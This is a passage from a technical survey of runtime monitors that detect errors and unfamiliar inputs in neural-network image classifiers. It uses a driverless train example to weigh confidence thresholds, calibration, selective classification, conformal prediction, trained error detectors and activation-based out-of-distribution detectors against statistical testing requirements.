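The train's existing test shows the same thing on a small scale. If a monitor had caught all 20 errors in the 20,000 images, the developers could claim a miss rate below about 14 percent. Multiplying this by the measured error rate of one in a thousand gives a remaining error rate of about 0.00014, close to the 0.00015 that the zero-failure rule gives for 20,000 images without an uncaught error. A monitor that misses some errors supports a weaker claim. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 errors, or 42.5 percent, but at the 99.99 percent confidence they require, this result supports a claim of only about 30 percent.

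The 30,000 errors must also be independent. If each miss lasts for a whole approach, the network misses only 0.0108 obstacles an hour on the open line, so one train would need about 2.8 million hours, or 317 years, to collect 30,000 independent errors.

Wrong labels make a monitor even harder to test. If one label in a thousand is wrong and the network usually gives the right answer on those images, about half of its apparent errors are labelling mistakes. A good monitor would accept these correct answers, but the test would count them as missed errors.

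Morikawa and Matsubara explain that under IEC 61508, engineers can treat a learned component as not safety-related if a sufficiently independent monitor protects against its failures. They must then develop the monitor to the safety integrity level originally assigned to the component. This can work well if the monitor applies a simple, verifiable rule. If the monitor is another neural network, its developers face the same difficulty of showing that a neural network is reliable enough, and a monitor that reads the first network's activations may not be independent enough.

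### Where cheaper errors come from

Developers can collect errors faster by causing them instead of waiting for them. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual methods, which include adding noise or fog to test images, simulating bad weather, and mixing in pictures of objects the network has never learned. At the highest brightness level in the example from Guérin and colleagues, the network got 62 percent of the images wrong, so about 48,000 images would supply 30,000 errors.

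This saves work only if the monitor misses the same share of manufactured errors as of natural ones, or if developers know how the two shares are related. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor caught only about a fifth of the errors on ordinary test images but every error on images with added Gaussian noise. Heavy noise changes the properties this monitor measures. A developer who tested it only on noisy images would report a miss rate of zero, even though it misses about four in five errors on ordinary images.

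Using simulated scenes requires a similar assumption. Bensalem and colleagues recommend simulation for rare and dangerous situations, but caution that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily realistic. Collecting errors from an older, weaker version of the network is also risky, because those errors may be easier to detect than the ones that remain after retraining.

Developers can instead search real recordings for difficult images, such as those from dusk or snowfall, and use importance sampling to correct for the selection. The errors they find this way occur on real images, but it may still take millions of images to find an error on one that looks easy, in a condition nobody thought to search for.

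A monitor with its own sensor could also shorten testing. If a radar missed obstacles for reasons unrelated to the network's errors, developers could measure its miss rate on all obstacles, including those the network recognises. At 7.2 obstacles an hour, the train would pass 30,000 of them in under six months. But that miss rate would also have to hold for the obstacles the network misses, and a test on ordinary obstacles cannot establish that.

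## Predicting errors from confidence and from trained error detectors

The simplest monitor needs no extra sensor or second network. It rejects the network's answer if the largest softmax value in the output, called the confidence, is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the driverless train would rely on a "clear" with a confidence of 0.95 but slow down if the confidence were 0.85.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made softmax confidence the standard against which researchers compare other error detectors, but it also warned that a softmax value is misleading on its own. Schotschneider and colleagues consider confidence-based monitors practical because they need no access to the network's layers or training data. The weakness of these monitors is that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, especially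 in unfamiliar scenes.

Confident errors are common on familiar images too. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The network gave 75 percent of its wrong answers with confidence above 0.7, and 63 percent with confidence above 0.8. A monitor that flags answers with confidence below 0.8 would therefore miss almost two-thirds of the errors.

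Researchers often summarise a confidence score by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, measured an AUC of 91.5 percent for the softmax value of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. But a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the correct answers also accepted 47.5 percent of the wrong ones. On the train, rejecting 5 percent of correct answers would cause about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

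For a network with two classes, this monitor has the same effect as lowering the score at which the network reports an obstacle. If the train brakes whenever the confidence in "clear" is below 0.99, it brakes whenever the softmax value for "obstacle" is above 0.01. The developers could set that threshold in the network's output without adding a monitor.

### Calibrated confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 percent should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

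$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where *Ŷ* is the predicted class, *Y* the correct one and *P̂* the confidence. To measure how far a network is from this, they sort *n* test images into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin *B*ₘ:

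$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested typically had an ECE of 4 to 10 percent. One with 110 layers reached 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, because its confidence was far above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that the way developers train networks is partly responsible. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still improve its training score by pushing the softmax values closer to 1. In one of their experiments, continued training reduced the test error from 29 to 27 percent but made the probabilities less accurate.

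Their preferred correction is temperature scaling. Developers divide every class score by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\hat{q}=\max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a number *T*, which is chosen on held-out images in a fraction of a second. With scores of 4 for "clear" and 1 for "obstacle", the confidence in "clear" is 0.95 at *T* = 1 and 0.82 at *T* = 2. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.48 to 1.86 percent.

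Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so the network makes the same errors. In a two-class network, the order of images from least to most confident also stays the same. Any threshold on the scaled values therefore rejects the same images as some threshold on the original values, so the monitor catches no additional errors. Corbière and colleagues raise this objection to temperature scaling in general, although with more than two classes the order can change somewhat.

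Even a perfectly calibrated network can make confident errors. Suppose the train's network processes 36,000 images in an hour, with a confidence of 0.9995 on 35,640 of them and 0.95 on the other 360. If it is calibrated, it gets about 18 images wrong in each group, for its usual total of 36 errors. A threshold between the two values rejects 1 percent of the images and catches half of the errors. The other half have a confidence of 0.9995, and the monitor can't reject them without rejecting every image.

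An accurate network can also have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for detecting errors. If the train's network had a confidence of 1 on every image, including the 0.1 percent it gets wrong, its ECE would be only 0.1 percent, but no confidence threshold could separate the errors from the correct answers. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues describe for high-risk uses, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. It would also be 0.1 percent here, because all the images would be in one bin.

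Calibration also depends on the source of the images. Guo and colleagues assume the held-out images and later images come from the same source. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. A temperature chosen on summer images may therefore leave the train's network overconfident in snow.

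### Disagreement between networks

Developers can also compare several answers to the same image by using an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. If four networks give "clear" a softmax value of 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.20, the average is 0.83, which is below a threshold of 0.9 and triggers an alarm. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, both during training and in operation on the train.

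Dropout sampling gets different answers from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a layer at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. In dropout sampling, the random switching continues after training, and a program runs the network several times on each image and raises an alarm if the results vary widely. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, states that this takes 10 to 50 runs per image, or 100 to 500 runs a second for the train's camera. If dropout affects only the last layer, the program can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last one.

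In published tests, dropout sampling improved little on the plain softmax value. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports nearly identical results for the two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, when each method accepted 60 percent of the images, the network's first choice was wrong on 10 percent of the accepted images with softmax and more than 20 percent with dropout sampling. Corbière and colleagues measured a slightly higher AUC for dropout sampling than for softmax on CIFAR-10, 92.1 against 91.5 percent, and a slightly lower one on photographs of house numbers.

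Corbière and colleagues suggest one reason. Their dropout monitor averages the softmax values from all runs and measures how evenly the average is spread over the classes. A 0.65 to 0.35 split gets the same score whether the class with 0.65 is right or wrong.

Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the networks make. If none of the training images showed a sofa on the track, five networks trained on them may all label a track with a sofa on it "clear" with high confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the errors of their most diverse networks, which suggests that such shared errors are common.

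### Trading coverage for accuracy

Selective classification treats a classifier and its monitor as one system that may decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of images on which it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If *g*(*x*) is 1 when the monitor accepts image *x* and 0 when it rejects it, and *ℓ*(*x*) is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, the selective risk is

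$$R=\frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

The denominator of the selective risk is the coverage, the fraction of answers the monitor accepts. If a monitor misses 10 percent of the train network's errors and rejects 1 percent of its correct answers, the coverage is 98.9 percent and the selective risk is 0.0101 percent. A stricter threshold usually lowers both the coverage and the selective risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a procedure for finding a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen target. It works with any confidence score and needs *m* labelled images that the developers did not use to train the network:

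1. Sort the images by confidence and place the threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted images, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Calculate an upper limit *b* on the true error rate among accepted images.
4. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Each round halves the part of the list still to be searched.

The limit *b* is the solution of

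$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}$$

Here *δ* is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ is the number of rounds. The left side is the probability of seeing at most *k* errors if the true error rate were *b*. When *k* = 0, this probability is (1 − *b*)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure rule. Dividing *δ* by the number of rounds compensates for trying several thresholds on the same images.

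For ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it. They set *δ* to 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9 percent confidence. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the results on the second set included:

| What counts as correct | Target error rate | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label among the top five | 1 percent | 38.1 percent | 0.85 percent |
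| Right label among the top five | 2 percent | 59.4 percent | 1.89 percent |
| Right label among the top five | 5 percent | 88.5 percent | 4.64 percent |
| Right label is the first choice | 2 percent | 25.9 percent | 1.64 percent |
| Right label is the first choice | 5 percent | 48.8 percent | 4.74 percent |

The error rate stayed below the target every time. With the older VGG-16 network, the monitor accepted only 53.5 percent of images at the 2 percent top-five error target, so a better classifier lets the monitor accept more images.

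Even the lowest target that Geifman and El-Yaniv report, 1 percent, is far too high for safety equipment. More labelled images would allow lower targets. With 25,000 images and *δ* = 0.001, the procedure cannot guarantee an error rate below about one in 2,600, even if the network makes no errors and the monitor accepts every image. To guarantee an error rate of at most one in ten million at 95 percent confidence, the developers would need about 62 million accepted images without an error. That is about twice the 30 million that the zero-failure rule requires, because the procedure allows for trying several thresholds.

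The guarantee holds only for images drawn independently from the same source as the labelled ones. It also covers all errors together, so it sets no limit on missed obstacles alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work. Low coverage would also be a problem, because a train system that rejected 40 percent of its images would reject 14,400 an hour.

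### Sets of classes with an average guarantee

Conformal prediction lets a classifier output a set of classes instead of one. Developers choose the share of cases, *α*, in which the set may leave out the correct class, for example one in a thousand.

A common version calculates 1 minus the softmax value of the correct class for each of *n* held-out labelled images. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the limit *q*. For a new image, the set *C* contains every class for which 1 minus the softmax value is no greater than *q*. If *q* is 0.98 and the network outputs 0.95 for "clear" and 0.05 for "obstacle", the set contains both classes, and the train slows down. If the network outputs 0.99 and 0.01, the set contains only "clear".

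The method guarantees that

$$P(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds for any network, even a poorly calibrated one, as long as the held-out images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images drawn at random from the same source are exchangeable. If the held-out images are all from summer, a new image taken in snow does not meet the condition.

Small values of *α* again require many images. At *α* = 0.001, the developers need at least 999. With fewer, the position they need is beyond the end of the list, so the method has to include every class, which makes the guarantee true but useless. For an *α* of one in ten million, they need about ten million.

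The guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hide a high error rate in a rare class. On the open line, 1 percent of images show an obstacle. If the set left out "obstacle" for 10 percent of those images and was always right on the others, it would fail on 0.1 percent of all images, the most that *α* = 0.001 permits, and the train would miss obstacles in 36 images an hour.

Developers can calibrate each class separately, which gives the guarantee for obstacles alone but requires at least 999 images of obstacles. Even then, the method could fail on every obstacle of one kind, such as fallen cables, if that kind makes up less than 0.1 percent of obstacles. The guarantee also does not mean that the method has a 99.9 percent chance of being right about any particular foggy image.

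The value of *α* also does not limit the error rate among the answers the train would act on. A set with both classes always contains the right one, so all the failures occur on the remaining images. If half of the sets contained both classes, up to 0.2 percent of the other answers could be wrong at *α* = 0.001. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the error rate among accepted answers directly.

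### Training a second program to find errors

Softmax values come from a network trained to classify images. Developers can also train a separate program to predict when that network is wrong.

Corbière and colleagues start from the softmax value of the true class. If a network gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.06 for a picture of a dog, its confidence is 0.90, but its value for the true class is only 0.06. The network is right whenever the true class has a value above 0.5, because no other class can have a higher one. With *K* classes, the network is wrong whenever that value is below 1/*K*. Between these two thresholds it can be right or wrong, though they found very little overlap between the values for right and wrong answers in practice. With two classes the thresholds are equal, so the value separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

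The true class is unknown in operation, so the researchers trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the softmax value that the classifier gives it. ConfidNet takes as input the activations just before the classifier's final layer. Its training labels are the softmax values that the finished classifier gives to the true class of each training image. The researchers kept the classifier fixed, trained five added layers, and then adjusted a copy of the classifier's earlier layers to improve the estimate.

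On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, ConfidNet raised the AUC from 91.5 to 92.1 percent. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, its miss rate was 44.9 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for the softmax value. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with a small network, the miss rate at the same false alarm rate fell from 5.56 to 3.33 percent. Those percentages match 5 and 3 missed errors out of 90, so the improvement may be two images.

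Xiao and colleagues built SelfChecker, a monitor that compares the network's inner layers with its final answer. Earlier research had shown that inner layers sometimes contain enough information to identify the correct class when the final layer gives a wrong one. SelfChecker uses the training images and their labels to estimate how each layer's activations are distributed for each class. For a new image, it finds the class that best fits each layer's activations. If at least half of the selected layers indicate a different class from the final answer, SelfChecker runs a further check meant to prevent false alarms, then normally raises an alarm.

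To select the layers, Xiao and colleagues tried every combination on held-out images and chose the one that gave the best alarms. This step is therefore trained on whether the network was right or wrong about each image. Across ten pairings of networks and image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SelfChecker caught 60.6 percent of errors on average and rejected 2.0 percent of correct answers. It added about 35 milliseconds per image, which would fit within the train's tenth of a second between images.

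The most accurate network in these tests classified 99.36 percent of the MNIST digits correctly. SelfChecker caught 62.5 percent of the network's errors, with a false alarm rate of 0.23 percent. At these rates, it catches about 40 errors in 10,000 digits, misses 24 and raises 23 false alarms, which brings the accuracy among the digits it accepts to about 99.76 percent. On the train, the same rates would let through 13.5 of the 36 wrong answers an hour and produce about 83 false alarms an hour.

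Arunan J uses the way activations change from layer to layer to predict errors. The monitor takes activations from five points in a ResNet-50 classifier and calculates frequency patterns and simple statistics such as average and variance. A small network then predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong. It learns from right and wrong answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, on rotated, shifted and noisy copies, and on images deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

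The reported AUC on CIFAR-10 is 79.0 percent, an average of three training runs that reached 90.9, 50.0 and 96.2 percent, so one of the three monitors was no better than guessing. The comparison with other methods is also hard to trust. The softmax value had an AUC of 50.5 percent in this experiment, whereas Corbière and colleagues measured 91.5 percent on the same dataset with a different network. The errors used for training and for evaluation both come from the validation images, and Arunan J does not describe separating them. If they overlap, the monitor may have memorised some of the errors it later appeared to detect.

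The frequency patterns also differ little between right and wrong answers. The average change between layers was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, while individual images typically varied by about 1. When Arunan J removed one of the frequency calculations, the AUC rose from 90.9 to 95.8 percent, though the two monitors had trained for different lengths of time. This experiment is only weak evidence that the method works.

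### A detector for missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a monitor to predict when an object detector will miss a person, the error that matters most to a vehicle. The detector, YOLOv8, draws boxes around objects instead of giving the whole image one class. When it misses a person, it draws no box, so there is no low confidence value to check.

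Their monitor compares YOLOv8's activations at three image scales with DINO's description of the same image. DINO is a foundation model, a network trained on a large, general collection of images for use in many tasks. The monitor converts each input into a list of 64 numbers, treats the two lists as arrows, and measures the angle between them. A small angle counts as safe and a large one triggers an alarm.

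The researchers used 64,115 images of people from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, to train the monitor, and kept a tenth of them to set its threshold. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and intended the threshold to reject 5 percent of the safe images. On 2,693 other COCO images, YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of all the people, and 84.5 percent of those in the images that the monitor accepted. It found only about 65 percent in the images accepted by detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which the next section explains.

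The monitor removes images in which YOLOv8 is likely to miss someone, but it does not find the missed people. Part of the gain may come from rejecting images of crowds. The test images contain four people on average, and one missed person makes the whole image unsafe, so busy scenes are more likely to be labelled unsafe. It might be acceptable for a train to slow down for every crowded platform, but a car's monitor would raise alarms constantly in a city centre. Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 also adds considerable computing time, which the researchers have not yet measured.

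### Few errors to learn from

A trained error detector needs examples of the network's errors, and a more accurate network makes fewer of them. In the train's test, the network missed only 15 obstacles. If the developers train a detector on those, they have none left to test it on, and collecting 1,000 misses would take about 670,000 images of obstacles.

If the MNIST network that SelfChecker monitored was as accurate on the 10,000 validation images as on the test images, it made about 64 errors on the validation images. SelfChecker selects layers separately for each of the ten predicted digits, so there would be an average of six or seven errors per digit for choosing among the 255 non-empty subsets of eight layers.

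There are more training images, but a network gets very few of them wrong because it has learned from them. Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's limited performance in their comparison to this shortage of errors. ConfidNet's labels are meant to reduce the problem, since even a correct answer has a softmax value to learn from. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues got slightly better results with these labels than with right-or-wrong labels.

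They also tried training ConfidNet on held-out images, where the classifier's errors are more typical of those in operation. They measured the result by plotting the share of alarms that were correct against the share of errors caught and taking the area under the curve. For one MNIST network, this area fell from 57.3 to 33.4 percent, because the classifier made few errors on a held-out set that was a tenth the size of the full one. Held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, and only slightly. The classifier there was right on 95.6 percent of training images but only 66.0 percent of held-out ones, so the held-out set contained plenty of errors. The YOLOv8 detector also provided many errors to train on, because it missed more than a third of the people in the test images, but a network accurate enough for a train would provide few.

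Developers can produce more errors by altering images, as Arunan J does, but a detector trained on those may learn to recognise the alterations. Real errors, however, come only from conditions that somebody has already photographed and labelled. Xiao and colleagues state that SelfChecker assumes inputs similar to its training and validation images. A detector trained on the 15 obstacles that the train's network missed might learn that the network tends to miss branches in low sun, but it would have no example of a sofa.

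Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on six new kinds of image, including drawings, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather, without retraining it or changing its threshold. Its AUC for telling safe from unsafe images fell from 92.9 percent on COCO to an average of 80.3 percent. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to a train, YOLOv8 found 71.4 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 66.1 percent without the monitor. Across all six kinds of image, the average rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 percent, so YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in images accepted as safe. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85 percent for new kinds of image as well, but they reached that figure only on COCO.

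## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and unusual activations

Unlike trained error detectors, out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors need no examples of the network's errors, so developers can fit them to familiar images alone. They raise an alarm when a new image differs too much from the training images, or when the network processes it too differently from those images.

Softmax confidence is a poor measure of familiarity. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Temperature scaling with *T* = 3 lowered these values, and rejecting pictures with confidence below 0.6 then removed many of the clothing pictures with little effect on the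 digits. But clothing was the only kind of unfamiliar picture tested, and the tutorial cites the experiment as an example of poor data collection.

### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train both on familiar images until the rebuilt images closely match the originals. The list is too short to describe every possible image, so the autoencoder should rebuild familiar kinds of image well and other kinds badly. If an image has *N* pixel values *x*ᵢ and the decoder returns the values *x̂*ᵢ, the reconstruction error is

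$$r(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The monitor raises an alarm if *r* exceeds a limit that the developers set using held-out familiar images. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a version that also checks whether the short list of numbers is typical of the training images.

Averaging the error over all pixels makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds an ordinary view of the track with an average squared error of 0.010, and a sofa covers 1 percent of the image with an error of 0.050. The error for the whole image rises only to 0.0104, and a change in the light could easily have a larger effect. Thick fog could even lower the error, because a plain grey image is easy to rebuild. Schotschneider and colleagues likewise conclude that monitors of the raw input detect obvious anomalies well but subtler ones poorly.

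### Distances between activations

Most OOD detectors use the classifier's activations instead of the raw image. For example, a late layer of ResNet-50 represents each image as 2,048 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a feature space. Images of the same class usually lie close together in this space, so a point far from all the training images suggests an unfamiliar input.

The simplest check flags a single activation when its value is more than three standard deviations from its average in training. If the activation follows a bell curve, this rejects 0.27 percent of familiar images, or about 97 an hour on the train. In a 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming a bell curve and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies that far from the average, so there could be up to 4,000 false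 alarms an hour.

Checking each activation separately also misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how activations vary together:

$$M(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for image *x*, *μ*_c is the average list for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair is correlated. The developers calculate the averages and the matrix from the training images. In operation, the monitor measures the distance to every class and compares the smallest distance with a threshold.

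Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image with activations of 2 and 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. An image with activations of 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, although neither value is unusual alone. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training images, which reduces the influence of variation unrelated to the classes.

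Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of a class. They measure the distance from a new image to its *k*-th closest training image in the feature space:

$$d_k(x)=\lVert h-h_{(k)}\rVert$$

where *h*₍ₖ₎ is the list of activations for that training image. Developers usually scale all the lists to the same length first. Choosing a *k* above 1 prevents one odd training image from making everything near it look familiar.

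This flexibility requires memory and computing time. Storing 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, lists nearest-neighbour detection among those that can be orders of magnitude slower than the simplest detectors.

### Scores from the network's output

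The energy score uses only the class scores *z*, before softmax:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

*T* is a temperature, often set to 1, and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image. Scores of 4 for "clear" and 1 for "obstacle" give an energy of −4.05, while scores of 14 and 11 give −14.05. Softmax gives "clear" a value of 0.95 in both cases because it depends only on the differences between scores. If ordinary images of the track usually produce a score above 10 for one of the classes, the energy shows that the first image is unusual.

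The energy check misses unfamiliar images that produce ordinary scores. If the network gives an image of a sofa on the track a score of 14 for "clear", the image has low energy and passes.

Several methods modify these output scores:

- ODIN divides the class scores by a temperature and slightly alters the image to increase the highest softmax value, which tends to rise more for familiar images.
- ReAct caps unusually large activations near the end of the network before it calculates the class scores, because unfamiliar images often produce a few extreme values.
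- ViM adds an imaginary extra class, whose score rises as the activations depart from the main directions of variation in the training data.

ODIN needs extra computation to find the right alteration for each image. ReAct needs much less, because it only replaces values above a fixed limit.

### Activation patterns and boxes

Researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check programs, have developed monitors that record what the network did in training. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons were active. A neuron is a unit that computes one activation, and it counts as active if that activation is above zero. Writing 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one gives a pattern such as 101.

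Their monitor keeps a separate set of patterns for each class, taken from the training images that the network classified correctly. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the set for the predicted class. It can also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one, which is the number of positions in which the two patterns differ. At a distance of 1, a monitor that has recorded 101 also accepts 001, 111 and 100.

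Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the size of the activations instead. For each class and each neuron *i*, they find the lowest and highest values among the correctly classified training images. In the notation of the 2023 tutorial, with a small optional margin *δ*, the limits are

$$m_i=\min_{\text{training}} h_i-\delta,\qquad M_i=\max_{\text{training}} h_i+\delta$$

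Together, these ranges form a box in the feature space. The monitor raises an alarm if any activation lies outside the box of the predicted class.

Suppose a layer in the train's network has three neurons, and three training images of clear track produced the activations (2.0, 0, 1.0), (3.0, 0, 1.4) and (0, 2.0, 0.6). The recorded patterns are 101 and 011. With no margin, the box runs from 0 to 3.0 for the first neuron, 0 to 2.0 for the second and 0.6 to 1.4 for the third. The network now classifies four new images as "clear":

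| Activations | Pattern | Pattern monitor, exact match | Pattern monitor, distance 1 | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0, 1.2) | 101 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (9.0, 0, 1.2) | 101 | accepts | accepts | alarm |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.0) | 111 | alarm | accepts | accepts |
| (0, 0, 0) | 000 | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The pattern monitor misses the activation of 9.0 because it records only whether a neuron is active. The box monitor misses the image in which the first two neurons are active together, a combination that never occurred in training. At a distance of 1, the pattern monitor accepts six of the eight possible patterns, so it is unlikely to detect anything.

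Henzinger and colleagues sort the training images of each class into clusters and give each cluster its own box, which reduces the weakness of a single box. If the first two training images form one cluster and the third forms another, the activations (1.5, 1.5, 1.0) lie outside both boxes and trigger an alarm. For patterns, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) proposes using several bits per neuron instead of one. Two bits can distinguish four ranges of values, which could separate 9.0 from 2.5.

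Cheng and colleagues increase the permitted Hamming distance until alarms on held-out images are rare and often coincide with wrong answers. On MNIST, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66 percent of images with exact matching, 2.01 percent at a distance of 1 and 0.6 percent at a distance of 2. For stop signs in a German traffic-sign collection, the alarm rate fell from 32.92 percent with exact matching to 4.58 percent at a distance of 3. On the train, rates of 0.6 and 4.58 percent would mean 216 and about 1,650 alarms an hour. The monitor also misses more errors at larger distances. At a distance of 2 on MNIST, about a third of the alarms were on misclassified digits, but the monitor caught only about 16 percent of all errors.

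Checking boxes takes less time and memory than checking patterns. In a laptop test by Henzinger and colleagues, the box monitor took 2 seconds to check four layers for 10,000 digits, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer with 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues had monitored only a quarter of the neurons in a layer of that size, choosing those with the most influence on the answer. According to the 2023 tutorial, a later version stores the patterns as plain arrays and uses a graphics processor to search them quickly.

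Shapes more complex than boxes can fit the training data more tightly, but they take more computation. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which also limit the combinations of values that each pair of neurons can take. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, and they caught fewer unfamiliar digits and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes rather than more complex shapes, partly because a program can store and check boxes efficiently.

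### What the guarantees cover

A box monitor never rejects an image that the developers used to build it. New familiar images can still fall outside, because the training images rarely include the most extreme values possible. If *n* training images and a new one are exchangeable, the chance that the new image has the lowest or highest value for a given neuron is at most 2/(*n* + 1). For *d* neurons and one box, the false alarm rate is therefore at most

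$$\frac{2d}{n+1}$$

With 84 neurons and 1,000 training images, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 17 percent. With 100,000 training images it is 0.17 percent, or 60 false alarms an hour on the train. The real rate could be higher, because the network was trained on these images and may process new ones differently. In Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, the traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and they had to enlarge the boxes by 10 percent.

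Henzinger and colleagues also show that false alarms disappear once no further image of a known class would enlarge the boxes. Developers cannot confirm that they have reached this point without seeing every possible image of a known class. The researchers simulated this condition by enlarging the boxes to include the test images, which guarantees that those images cause no false alarms.

Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one because it raises an alarm only when a pattern is absent from the records. This helps engineers trace alarms, but neither an alarm nor its absence establishes whether the network's answer is right. Dario and colleagues add that an alarm based on activations does not reveal its cause, since the image may be unusual or the network may have misread an ordinary one. They therefore classify such detectors as monitors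 of the model's scope, although most of the literature calls them OOD detectors.

Boxes can also support formal verification. The 2023 tutorial describes how developers can start a proof at an inner layer and show that no combination of activations inside the box leads to a dangerous output. In operation, the box monitor then checks that the activations are inside the box. Starting at an inner layer makes the proof much easier, because it covers only the last part of the network and doesn't have to describe all possible images. However, the proof leaves out the earlier layers. If they produce the same activations for a sofa on the track as for an empty track, the train will hit the sofa even though the proof is correct.

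### The cost of accepting 95 percent of familiar images

All of these detectors except the exact pattern and box checks produce a score that needs a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. The other 5 percent of familiar images cause false alarms, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

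On the train, this again means about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, or 3.6 an hour, and the detector misses 30 percent of them. It then raises about 2.5 true alarms an hour, so only one alarm in about 715 is true.

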